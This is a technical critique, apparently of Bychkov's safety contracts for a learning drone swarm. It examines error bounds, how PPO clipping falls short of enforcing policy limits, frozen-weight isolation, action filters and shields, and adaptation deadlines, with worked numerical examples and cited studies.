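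| Drones | Error bound | Implied policy change (at most 1 is possible) | Bound as a share of the best reward, according to Bychkov | The same share on a consistent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.2 | 2.05 | 47% | 472% |
| 30 | 75.1 | 3.44 | 25% | 751% |
| 100 | 129.3 | 6.15 | 13% | 1,293% |

The two percentages differ because Bychkov uses two reward scales. The bound assumes a reward of at most 1 per step for the whole swarm, so ten steps can earn at most 10. To get the percentages, Bychkov divides by a best reward of about 100 for ten drones, which assumes that each drone can earn 1 per step. If the drones' rewards do add up this way, the swarm can earn up to 10 per step, and the coordination and meta-learning terms must also grow tenfold. On either scale, the bound is more than four times the best possible reward. The mismatch between the scales also produces the trend from which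 Bychkov concludes that larger swarms compensate for drift by averaging.

A smaller step limit helps only up to a point. The implied policy change falls below 1 when the step limit is under 0.000045 for ten drones, or under 0.000014 for a hundred. But even if the Hebbian updates stopped, encoder error would still contribute 3 to the bound and meta-learning 6, for a total of 9 when the best reward is 10. If the engineer cuts both of these to a tenth and lowers the step limit to 0.00001, the bound is about 4.7, so the formula guarantees the swarm roughly half the best reward. The drones then adapt much more slowly, because moving the weights by a distance of 1 takes at least 33 minutes, compared with at least 200 seconds under the original limit.

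### Weak points in the derivation

Even the figure of 4.7 is too optimistic, because the formula behind it, Lemma 6, is false as stated. According to the lemma, if two policies differ by at most ε in every situation, their total rewards over H steps differ by at most 2HεR. This bound accounts for the different actions in each step but not for the different situations those actions lead to.

For example, a drone might earn 1 per step while it flies and −1 per step once it has crashed. The old policy never crashes. The new one is identical except that it makes a fatal move with probability 0.05 in each step. Over ten steps, Lemma 6 allows a difference of 1.0 in expected reward, but the new policy has a 40% chance of crashing and its expected reward is 4.75 lower.

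A correct version has to let the difference between the two policies build up. After t steps, the probability that they have reached different situations can be as high as tε. Summing over the steps gives a limit of H(H + 1)εR, which is 5.5 in this example. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound for language models that write T words or word parts. Its error term contains the factor T(T − 1), so it also grows roughly with the square of the length. For the swarm, the correction multiplies the coordination and meta-learning terms by 5.5.

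The horizon of 10 is also questionable. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the standard horizon would be 100 steps. Bychkov cuts it to 10 because a meta-update every ten coordination cycles is supposed to redirect the swarm, but acknowledges that nobody has proved that it does. The paper recommends making meta-updates more frequent because this shortens the horizon and lowers the computed bound, but it offers no evidence that the swarm would lose less reward.

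Bychkov calls assumption A8 the central one. The usual formulas for comparing two policies require a fixed environment, but each drone's environment includes the other drones, so it changes whenever they learn. A8 assumes that a fixed reference environment exists in which a given change of embeddings reduces reward by at least as much as it does in the real swarm. The paper gives no way to construct this environment or test whether it exists.

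In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) prove, without such an assumption, a limit on how much an agent can lose when all the agents change at once. Its penalty term grows with the number of agents multiplied by the sum of their policy changes. Suppose each of ten drones changes its policy by 0.0015, as the chain allows for a single Hebbian update, and no action is worth more than 1 above the average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is almost 3,000, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. Bychkov's corresponding term is 0.3, and much of the apparent precision of that 0.3 therefore comes from A8.

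According to Theorem 4, the error doesn't accumulate without limit, because none of the three terms depends on time. Bychkov adds that the error may still oscillate, wander or grow until it reaches the bound. However, the coordination term counts only the drift within one two-second cycle. This assumes that the coordinator starts each cycle as good as it can be for the embeddings it receives, which none of the six contracts requires. If the coordinator moves a little further from that optimum in each of an hour's 1,800 cycles, the formula leaves out the accumulated shortfall.

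Bychkov also tries to show that the conditions are necessary by removing them one at a time. Without clamping, for instance, the bound for 30 drones rises from 75 to 1,577. The higher bound is a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't show that the swarm would perform worse.

### Leaving room before the nearest violation

Meta-learning changes the settings of the other levels, including the Hebbian rule, so it could break their contracts. For each contract, Bychkov defines the robustness margin as the distance from the current settings to the nearest settings that violate it. By Theorem 3, no contract breaks if an update is smaller than the smallest margin.

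The speed controller's weight must lie between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.85 the margin is 0.15, so an update of 0.1 is safe in either direction. That update may leave a margin of only 0.05, and a second update of 0.1 could then take the weight out of range. The engineer has to recompute the margin after each update, and the permitted steps shrink as the settings approach a violation. In the swarm, a meta-update moves the settings by at most 0.00001 every 20 seconds, so a margin of 0.01 would last for at least five and a half hours.

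In this example the margin is obvious. For complicated contracts, Bychkov suggests numerical approximation, but any error must underestimate the margin. Suppose an engineer tests various weights and the nearest failure found is at 1.1. The estimated margin is 0.25, so an update of 0.2 looks safe, but it moves the weight to 1.05, outside the permitted range. A search for failures can err only by overestimating the margin, because the nearest failure it finds is never closer than the nearest one that exists.

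A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on how far the weights can move before they violate the contract. Suppose a drone's worst error in estimating distance is 0.8 metres, the contract allows 1 metre, and each unit of change in the weights changes the error by at most 4 metres, which makes the constant 4. The nearest violation is then at least 0.2/4 = 0.05 away. Overstating the constant as 8 reduces this margin to 0.025, which only slows learning, but understating it as 1 raises the margin to 0.2 and may permit an update that breaks the contract.

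Theorem 3 also treats each contract as a condition on the meta-level settings alone. But a contract such as GNN-C1 also depends on the drones' weights, which change 1,000 times in the 20 seconds between two meta-updates. A margin that was correct after one meta-update may be out of date by the next. The engineer needs a margin that holds for all the weights the drones can reach in that time.

### Limiting the policy instead

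The drone can enforce a limit on weights exactly and for every input at once. But weight changes of the same size can affect the network's outputs by very different amounts. In many common networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A step of 0.0001 in the second layer then has ten times its previous effect. MARL-C1 avoids this by limiting the change in the probabilities of actions, which is closer to the behavior that matters.

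Enforcing MARL-C1 is harder. The swarm's coordinator learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the July paper proposes to verify MARL-C1 "by inspecting the PPO clipping parameter", which is usually about 0.2. Suppose a drone turned left with probability 0.5 and the turn went better than expected. PPO makes the turn more likely, but once the probability reaches 0.6, or 1.2 times its old value, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. For actions that went badly, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.8 times its old value.

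If these ratios stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every action, MARL-C1 would hold, because total variation distance is half the average distance of the ratio from 1 and so could be at most 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also points out that bounded ratios are enough to bound the total variation. But PPO clips the objective, whereas NP-C1 clamps the update itself. Clipping the objective removes a reason to move further but doesn't restrict the movement.

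The ratios can leave the range in the first step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that all ratios start at 1, where clipping has no effect. The first step is therefore identical to one without clipping, and a large learning rate can raise the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.9 at once. After that, the sample no longer influences training, so it can't pull the policy back, a flaw that *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the policy can move arbitrarily far beyond the range in this way.

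Updates from other situations can also push the policy further out of range. All situations share the same weights, so learning to turn left near a tree may make the drone more likely to turn left near a wall, even after clipping has switched off the samples with walls. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that a ratio outside the range moves further out whenever the overall update points in the wrong direction for that sample. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios rose above 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

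This gets worse when a network can no longer distinguish between situations. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots and tracked the network's features, the values in its last hidden layer. Under prolonged training on changing data, the features of different situations grew more alike, so an update for one situation increasingly affected the others. The ratios strayed furthest around the time the features collapsed, and the agents' performance then collapsed and didn't recover. This happened in three of six games and three of four robot tasks. Penalizing large changes to the features between updates prevented the collapse in two of the games. The swarm's coordinator may be especially prone to this problem because the embeddings it receives keep changing.

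Even a ratio within the range can hide a large change, because PPO computes the ratio only for the action the agent took. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the probability of one action falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which is within the range, but the total variation distance is at least 0.19. The combined probability of the other actions rises from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, but PPO doesn't check this because none of them was in the sample. In a drone, one of those actions could be accelerating towards an obstacle.

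Clipping can still keep the average change in policy small. Sun and colleagues trained teams of agents in the video game StarCraft with a clipping parameter of 0.1. Some ratios exceeded 1.2, but the average total variation distances stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, these distances spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. The result depended on other settings, though, and the ratios drifted further when the agents reused the same data more often. Engstrom and colleagues also found that well-tuned PPO agents kept the average change small, even though their largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

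The learning rate may matter more than the clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that with a small learning rate, PPO stayed close to the old policy in all eight robot simulations even without clipping. Two theoretical results also rely on something other than clipping to limit the change. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPO converges, but has to assume a separate limit on the policy's change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the ratios stay bounded for a certain class of policies, but the proof relies on a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and clipping never becomes active.

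An engineer who reads "0.2" in a configuration file learns how the coordinator trains but nothing definite about MARL-C1. The file also doesn't show the drift in the embeddings, which changes the policy even when the coordinator isn't learning.

### Enforcing a limit on the policy

The simplest remedy is to measure how much each proposed update changes the probabilities. The coordinator computes the old and new probabilities in a few thousand stored situations and takes the largest total variation distance between them. If it exceeds the limit, the coordinator halves the update and tries again. In the example from Qi and colleagues, it would find the 0.19 immediately. Because the check covers only a sample of situations, it can show that an update violates the contract but not that it satisfies it.

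Several researchers have tried to fix the algorithm instead. Wang and colleagues add an incentive that pulls the policy back once it has moved too far, as measured by the KL divergence instead of the ratio. Qi and colleagues ignore a sample when an estimate of the total variation distance gets too large, which made training more stable in their experiments with language models. Both changes make large policy shifts less likely, but they still work through the training objective, so a contract that relies on them needs the measurement as well.

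The coordinator can guarantee MARL-C1 in every situation by keeping its old network and using the newly trained one with a probability of only 0.05 at each decision. The probability of any action is then 0.95 times the old value plus 0.05 times the new one, so the total variation distance is at most 0.05, whatever the new network does. Proving this bound requires neither samples nor Lipschitz constants. However, the coordinator has to store every network it still uses, and training a single network to imitate the mixture would lose the guarantee.

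For a swarm, the engineer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each drone or to all of them together. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the sum of the agents' policy changes grew almost in proportion to their number, and they recommend dividing the permitted total by the number of agents. If ten drones choose their actions independently and each may change its policy by 0.1, their joint behaviour can change by as much as 0.65. To keep the joint change under 0.1, each drone should change by no more than 0.01. However, Sun and colleagues found that with a clipping parameter as low as 0.01, teams of five and eight agents learned too slowly to improve much.

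Policy changes allowed in each cycle accumulate over time, just as weight changes do. A coordinator that replaces 5% of its behaviour in each two-second cycle follows its original policy in only 36% of decisions after 40 seconds. If the contract has to hold for the whole flight, the engineer must also limit the distance from the approved policy, for instance by never letting the original network's share fall below 80%. This keeps the total variation distance within 0.2 as long as the embeddings don't change.

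## Keeping safety-relevant behaviour fixed while the rest learns

Limiting the size of a policy change doesn't control which behaviours change. If MARL-C1 allows the coordinator a change of 0.05, all of it could go into braking less often. NP-C2 instead protects particular responses by requiring that, for every input x in the set X_danger, a drone's safety output stay as it was before learning began.

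### Proof by freezing

Bychkov splits each drone's weights into plastic ones, which the Hebbian rule changes, and frozen ones, which it skips. If the safety output depends only on the raw input and the frozen weights, an update doesn't change the output for a given input. By Hoare's rule of iteration, the output stays the same after any number of updates.

This proof needs no Lipschitz constants and no limit on the learning rate. It also never uses X_danger, so the result holds for every input, and Bychkov's failure to define that set doesn't affect it. The difficulty is the condition that the output depends on nothing else, which the March paper supports only with the words "architectural isolation, safety mask".

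### What breaks the proof

Freezing one weight doesn't keep a behaviour fixed if the behaviour also depends on weights that can still change. Suppose a drone's brake command is 2h, where h is the output of a hidden neuron and equals the closing speed times a weight w. The engineer freezes the 2, but training keeps changing w because the steering also depends on it. If w falls from 1 to 0.5, the drone brakes half as hard, and a check that compares the frozen weight with its stored copy still passes.

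| What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | The brake output reads a hidden neuron that the steering also trains | Trace every path back from the output and look for plastic weights; then set all plastic weights to random values and compare outputs |
| Inputs that pass through learning parts | The braking rule is frozen, but a network that still learns estimates the distance | Replay raw sensor recordings through the whole chain, from sensor to brake command, with the plastic weights randomised |
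| Normalisation statistics | A layer rescales its inputs by a running average that follows recent data | Compare every stored number, not only the weights, after a long run on unusual data |
| Decay of frozen weights | The program blocks the learning terms for frozen weights but still applies the decay term | Run an hour's worth of updates and compare the frozen weights with the stored copy |
| A learning part after the safety output | A learned switch decides whether the brake command reaches the motors | Force the brake command on and check the motors under many settings of the plastic weights |

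Normalisation statistics are easy to overlook because they aren't weights. Suppose a frozen layer makes a drone brake when the distance is more than 1.2 standard deviations below average. If the average is 20 metres and the standard deviation is 10, the drone brakes at 8 metres. After a long flight among trees, the average might be 10 metres and the standard deviation 5, so the drone brakes at 4 metres. In PyTorch, a deep learning library, switching off training for a layer's weights doesn't stop these statistics from updating. The programmer also has to put the layer into evaluation mode.

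The decay error accumulates slowly but becomes large. With the swarm's constants, decay can shrink a weight by 0.0015% per update. If clamping never shortened an update, a supposedly frozen weight would fall to about 7% of its original value over the 180,000 updates in an hour.

Setting the plastic weights to random values is a better test than a real flight, which may change them too little to reveal a connection. But a connection may be active only for certain inputs, so matching outputs on a sample of inputs don't prove isolation. Tracing the paths proves it if the trace includes everything between the sensor and the motors.

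The embeddings that Bychkov feeds to the coordinating network are one such path, because they depend on each drone's plastic weights. Any safety response based on the coordinator's output therefore changes as the drones learn, even if every weight in the coordinator is frozen.

### Masks and behaviour trees

The July design has more safeguards between a decision and the motors. Under MARL-C2, a mask sets the coordinator's probability of every unsafe action to zero. For example, if there is a wall ahead and the coordinator's probabilities are 0.5 for turning left, 0.3 for turning right and 0.2 for flying straight, the mask removes the last option and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375.

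Bychkov proposes verifying MARL-C2 by static analysis, inspecting the program without running it. This can show that the mask exists and that the policy network can't reach the safety actions, but not that the list of unsafe actions is right. The paper gives no rule for computing that list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to compute it. Its software takes a model of the environment, calculates the risk of every action in every situation before training starts, and masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents in a simulated grid world with lava still committed a few violations, because a threshold above zero permits some risk. The method also needs a model that covers every situation, which is feasible for a grid world but not for a forest.

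Three contracts govern the behaviour tree. BT-C1 places the safety branch before the mission branch. The tree starts from the top at every tick, or decision cycle, so it reaches the mission branch only if no safety action is needed. BT-C2 requires the tree to respond to an emergency signal within one tick, which an engineer can test by injecting a signal and timing the response. BT-C3 confines learned policies to the leaf nodes of the mission branch and gives them no access to safety actions.

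BT-C2 doesn't specify how long a tick lasts. The tree belongs to the coordinating level, which runs once every 0.1 to 1 second, and a drone flying at 12 m/s covers 1.2 to 12 metres in that time. The order of the branches helps only if the safety branch starts early enough. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) uses the same order, with an emergency subtree that might, for example, move a robot away from a cliff edge, but this works only if the subtree starts while the robot can still stop before the edge.

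### Unchanged output is not unchanged safety

A simple example contradicts Bychkov's conclusion that these contracts guarantee the swarm never enters a dangerous state. Bychkov calls the guarantee unconditional because it is meant to hold even if learning diverges or communication fails.

Suppose a drone has a frozen rule that brakes at 5 m/s² as soon as its sensor detects an obstacle, and the sensor has a range of 10 metres. Before learning, the drone flies at 8 m/s and needs 8²/10 = 6.4 metres to stop. It then learns that flying faster lets it search more ground and speeds up to 12 m/s, at which it needs 14.4 metres to stop. The rule still brakes as soon as the sensor detects the obstacle, and just as hard, but the drone hits the obstacle at √(144 − 100), or about 6.6 m/s. NP-C2 holds throughout, and so do BT-C1 to BT-C3, because the safety branch responded first and on time. MARL-C2 would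 have helped only if its mask of unsafe actions had included flying at 12 m/s, and Bychkov describes no such mask for the Hebbian controller, which also learns.

*Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs* (2022) reports the same pattern in a flight experiment. A person stepped in front of a small drone, leaving it about 1.5 metres to react. The drone avoided the person at peak speeds of 1.36, 1.65 and 1.93 m/s but collided at 2.66 m/s. Some high-speed crashes happened because the drone became unstable when it braked suddenly, so the stopping-distance formula can underestimate the distance needed.

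The frozen rule is safe only from certain states, and the contract needs a clause that keeps the learning part within them. The earlier contract for avoiding collisions requires full braking within a measured distance of 0.1v² + 0.2v + 3.1 metres. At 12 m/s this danger zone begins 19.9 metres from the obstacle, where a 10-metre sensor detects nothing. The whole zone has to lie within the sensor's range R, which gives the missing clause:

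0.1v² + 0.2v + 3.1 ≤ R

With a sensor range of R = 10 metres, the drone may fly at up to 7.3 m/s, so even the original 8 m/s was too fast once the contract allows for delay and error. In fog that halves the sensor's range, the limit drops to 3.4 m/s. The limit also depends on braking. If a heavy load reduces braking to 3 m/s², a drone at 8 m/s needs 10.7 metres to stop, even though its speed and its rule are unchanged.

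In assume-guarantee terms, the frozen rule assumes that the speed limit holds, and the learning part must guarantee it. Since nobody has proved anything about the learning part, ordinary code between the policy and the motors should enforce the limit.

A different emergency manoeuvre leads to a different limit. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, derive one for a drone that dodges sideways:

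drone speed ≤ (R − s)/(t_react + t_dodge) − obstacle speed

Here s is the distance the drone must keep from the obstacle. With s at 0.8 metres and a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², the dodge takes 0.4 seconds. The system reacts in 0.075 seconds, so a range of 10 metres would allow a closing speed of up to about 19 m/s. If the obstacle approaches at 8 m/s, the drone itself can fly at no more than about 11 m/s. The drone avoided thrown balls in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. A longer sensor range or a more agile drone would raise the limit, but a faster computer would hardly help because processing a radar frame took only 14 milliseconds.

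### Filtering actions instead

An action filter checks each action the learner proposes and replaces those that fail, so the check doesn't depend on which weights produced the action. For the example drone, a filter could reject any acceleration that would take it above 7.3 m/s and apply full braking inside the danger zone.

Engineers have built such filters under several names. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a "shield" placed after the learner replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The Simplex architecture, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. It was originally designed for testing and updating controllers on running systems, which a learning drone in effect does at every update. In *Keeping Intelligence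 under Control* (2018), Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi propose a monitor that blocks actions likely to violate an invariant and also lowers the learner's reward for proposing them. Monitors for language-model agents can block actions in much the same way.

If its assumptions hold, a filter guarantees that every executed action meets the safety condition, however the learner has changed. One assumption is that the check finishes in time. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a car that checks whether it can cross an intersection within two seconds, but the light turns red before the monitor finishes. A less precise check is faster but may miss violations.

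Another assumption is that a safe action exists. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, simulates a filter that considers only accelerations that keep the drone clear of obstacles and applies the one closest to the proposed acceleration. The filter has a version of the missing clause, a limit on how fast the drone may approach, which is about 4.6 m/s at 3.5 metres from an obstacle's safety zone. In a course with three obstacles, the drone stayed clear when it could accelerate by 0.75 m/s² or more. With a maximum of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no acceptable acceleration at 352 of the time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a safety zone with a margin of only 0.45 metres. The drone followed the planned path more closely in this run than in any other in the comparison, because it failed to swerve.

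The fallback controller also has to work from wherever it takes over. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning When to Act* that their fallback controller brings a system back towards balance, but only for a linear approximation near the balance point and only while the motors stay below their limits. Their most realistic drone model failed the numerical check that the proof requires. The learned controller still flew that model well in simulation without triggering the fallback, but these tests don't guarantee that it always will.

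### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A filter guarantees nothing about the learner itself. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object in *SAFEADAPT* that filters may mask the forgetting of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. They trained agents to cross a grid of ice with holes in it, then let them adapt to a new layout without any safeguard. Back on the original layout, the adapted agents still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where a wrong move was dangerous, but only 10% of their runs avoided the holes. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for the first layout raised this to 60%. A filter would have prevented the falls, but it would also have hidden that the agents had forgotten how to avoid them.

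An agent can violate safety rules more often when its task changes, even if the rules stay the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a simulated robot's violations spiked when its task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button. Unsafe behaviour may also not show up in task success rates. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a real robot completed about 80% of its tasks with or without a filter, but was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without one.

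*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured how much a policy can depend on its filter. In simulation, three agents started on a circle and had to get past four obstacles to reach the opposite side. During training, a central filter corrected their actions and prevented every collision. The researchers then removed the filter and ran 300 test episodes for each training method. They also tested the policies, without retraining, with 16 agents and two obstacles.

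| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (a standard algorithm) | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic plus distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

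The standard algorithm failed because the filter masked the consequences of the agent's mistakes. If an agent proposes to fly into an obstacle and the filter steers it past, the agent records the proposed move as a success. Learning only from the corrected actions removes this error, but the training data still contain almost no near-collisions, since the filter prevented them. Distillation fills this gap by generating artificial near-collisions, running the filter on each one, and training the policy to imitate the filter's output.

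Gadipudi and colleagues also flew groups of three or five small quadrotors without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every quadrotor reached its goal without contact. However, the policies had stopped learning before these tests. A quadrotor that keeps learning could forget the distilled behaviour too, unless it repeats the distillation as it learns.

Earlier results are mixed on whether agents trained with a shield behave safely once it is removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained without a shield avoided violations better than shielded ones once the shield was off. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared 880 agents and found that they sometimes, but not always, came to depend on the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents whose shield was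 phased out gradually committed some violations, but far fewer than agents that never had a shield.

One reply is that the filter should stay in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needing corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations with a valid filter, and rewards at least as high as those of the comparison methods. Some violations remained with an approximate filter.

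Dependence on the filter therefore matters only if the filter can fail or become unavailable. An onboard braking filter needs only the drone's own sensors and can stay on for the whole flight. The central filter in the experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues needs every agent's position and proposed action, which a drone that has lost radio contact can't supply. Its computing time also rises from 0.3 milliseconds for three agents to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available for each decision.

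An engineer who keeps the filter can still switch it off to test the learner alone. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) did this with a real four-legged robot that learned in 15-second episodes, switching off the fallback controller during the twentieth. For a drone, it is safer to run this test in a simulator with a copy of the current weights. As a third approach, Anisimov and colleagues propose certifying a region of weights in advance and keeping every update inside it, which requires neither frozen weights nor a filter.

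## Limiting how long an adaptation may take

A drone can keep every update small and every safety response intact and still adapt too slowly. If the wind picks up while a swarm searches a forest, the drones fly with an unsuitable strategy until they have learned a better one. Contract ML-C1 sets a deadline for this. Bychkov's July paper gives the formula

T_adapt = K × T_sim + T_deploy ≤ T_critical

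K is the number of learning steps, T_sim is the time each step takes in the swarm's simulated copy of itself, and T_deploy is the time it takes to send the new strategy to the drones. With the paper's typical values, five steps of 0.5 seconds each plus 2 seconds for deployment take 4.5 seconds. The limit, T_critical, is 10 seconds.

### A deadline alone is easy to meet

The engineer chooses K and so decides whether the swarm meets the deadline. Up to 16 steps fit into 10 seconds. Zero steps also satisfy the contract, since the swarm then resends its old strategy.

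Suppose the wind pushes the drones 4 metres off their planned paths, and the search requires an error of at most 0.5 metres. If each learning step halves the error, five steps reduce it to 0.125 metres. If each step removes only a tenth of it, 2.4 metres remain after five. Both adaptations take 4.5 seconds and satisfy ML-C1. At the slower rate, the swarm would need 20 steps, or 12 seconds in total, to reach 0.5 metres.

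Learning can also make the drones perform worse. The swarm uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a few learning steps give good results on a new task. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) reports that these steps significantly lowered performance on some control tasks, even within the range of tasks used for training.

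A better contract has a joint clause requiring that, within 10 seconds of the change, each drone either flies with a new strategy that keeps the error under 0.5 metres or has started its timeout response. The clause must also specify when to measure the error. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) is about robots that try new gaits after losing the use of a leg. Each trial changes the robot's pose and speed, which affects the next trial. The researchers therefore scored the final gait separately from the whole recovery in 108 simulated tasks.

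The simplest response to a timeout is to keep the old strategy, as Bychkov's swarm does when its groups lose contact with each other. But that strategy has stopped working, so the drones should at least slow down.

*Contracts-based Control Integration into Software Systems* (Křikava, Collet and colleagues, 2017) puts deadlines and timeout responses into contracts for a web server that sends smaller files when it is busy. One contract requires the server's controller to run within 6 seconds of each new log entry. The program can check this only while it is running, so it detects a missed deadline only after the deadline has passed. It can then carry on, restart the faulty component or pass the problem to a higher level. The paper's sample code for a slow sensor is meant to ignore the first few timeouts, then alternate between two versions of the sensor, and give up at the tenth timeout. But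 one case covers fewer than five timeouts and another covers more than five, so the program gives up at exactly five. Engineers therefore need to test the timeout response as carefully as the learning.

### What the formula omits

ML-C1 limits only the time spent on learning and deployment, but the drones fly badly from the moment the wind changes. The swarm detects the change by comparing measurements such as its coverage rate with the simulation's predictions, and starts to adapt when the gap exceeds a threshold. In the July paper, the level that makes this comparison runs every 1 to 10 seconds, so detecting the change could take as long as the whole limit. In Bychkov's March paper, the swarm adapts every 20 seconds or on a trigger, so if a change is too small to set off the trigger, the swarm may not start adapting for up to 20 seconds.

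The March paper also leaves out communication delays. It gives typical network diameters of 3 hops for 10 drones and 8 hops for 100. Suppose the 2 seconds for deployment are enough for 8 hops, at 0.25 seconds per hop, when no message gets lost. Real links do lose data. In the flight tests of *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a workstation steered a quadrotor using its video, and the system dropped 30.5% of the frames it received.

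If the drones' messages are lost at that rate, independently of each other, and the drones resend them immediately, a strategy needs 11.5 attempts on average to cross 8 hops. For a 99.9% chance of arrival, the engineer has to allow 21 attempts, or 5.25 seconds. For 3 hops, 11 attempts (2.75 seconds) are enough. Delivery would take longer if the losses came in bursts.

The table adds the missing terms under three assumptions: the swarm needs two checks a second apart to confirm a change, the slowest learning step takes 0.7 seconds instead of the typical 0.5, and checking the new weights takes 1 second. The time needed to check the weights depends heavily on the method.

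| | ML-C1 | 10 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | not counted | 2 s | 2 s |
| Five learning steps | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Checking the new weights | not counted | 1 s | 1 s |
| Sending the strategy | 2 s | 2.75 s | 5.25 s |
| Total | 4.5 s | 9.25 s | 11.75 s |

The larger swarm misses the deadline with five learning steps. It could meet the deadline with two, but the error would then still be 1 metre, even if each step halved it.

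The 10-second limit also needs a justification. If the wind pushes a drone sideways at 0.5 m/s towards a tree 5 metres away, the drone hits the tree after 10 seconds. A fallback controller must therefore prevent collisions throughout the adaptation.

The engineer also has to decide whether the drones keep learning while they wait. In 10 seconds, a drone can make 500 Hebbian updates and move its weights by 0.05. Under Bychkov's Lipschitz constants, that could change its policy by up to 0.75, so by the time the new strategy arrives, the drones may behave quite differently from the simulated ones. Pausing the Hebbian updates avoids this, but it also disables the only mechanism that could compensate for the wind during the wait.

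### Fewer steps each time

ML-C2 requires that, on average, each new situation takes no more learning steps than the one before. A swarm that always takes five steps trivially meets this requirement. The contract is only informative if K is the number of steps needed to reach a given quality.

Bychkov bases the proof on convergence results for strongly convex losses. The loss is the error that learning tries to reduce, as a function of the weights. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction like a bowl, so it has exactly one lowest point. Neural networks don't have such losses, because swapping two different hidden neurons changes the weights but not the network's behaviour, so any lowest point would have an equally low one elsewhere. Bychkov concedes that the assumption of strong convexity may fail in search and rescue.

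The cited theory doesn't establish ML-C2. Bychkov credits the strongly convex result to *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019), but that paper studies nonconvex losses and a single learning step per task. It proves that MAML reaches starting weights where the slope of its objective is almost zero, which can happen at a poor solution.

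*Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) covers several steps per task, but its proof requires a lower learning rate as the number of steps increases. For N steps, the learning rate times a constant that bounds how sharply the loss can curve must stay below 2^(1/(2N)) − 1. This limit is 0.41 for one step and 0.072 for five. Five steps at the highest permitted rate add up to 0.36, so on a constant slope they move the weights less than a single step at its own highest permitted rate.

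*Online Meta-Learning* (2019) assumes strong convexity and limits the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does across all tasks combined than it would have from the best single starting point. Because the limit applies only to the total, the fiftieth task can still take longer than the forty-ninth.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) proves the closest result, a lower bound on how many steps meta-learning saves on average, again under strong convexity. But it compares meta-learning with ordinary training on the same task, whereas ML-C2 compares one situation with the next.

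Even with a perfectly bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps depends on how far the solution is from the starting weights. If each step halves the distance and the swarm has to get within 0.125 of the solution, a solution at distance 1 takes three steps and one at distance 8 takes six. Because ML-C2 concerns averages, a single hard case doesn't violate it, but a lasting move from forests to flooded towns could. An engineer could instead set a requirement that anyone with the simulator can test: on a fixed set of simulated situations, the updated meta-learner must reach the required error in no more steps on average than the approved version.

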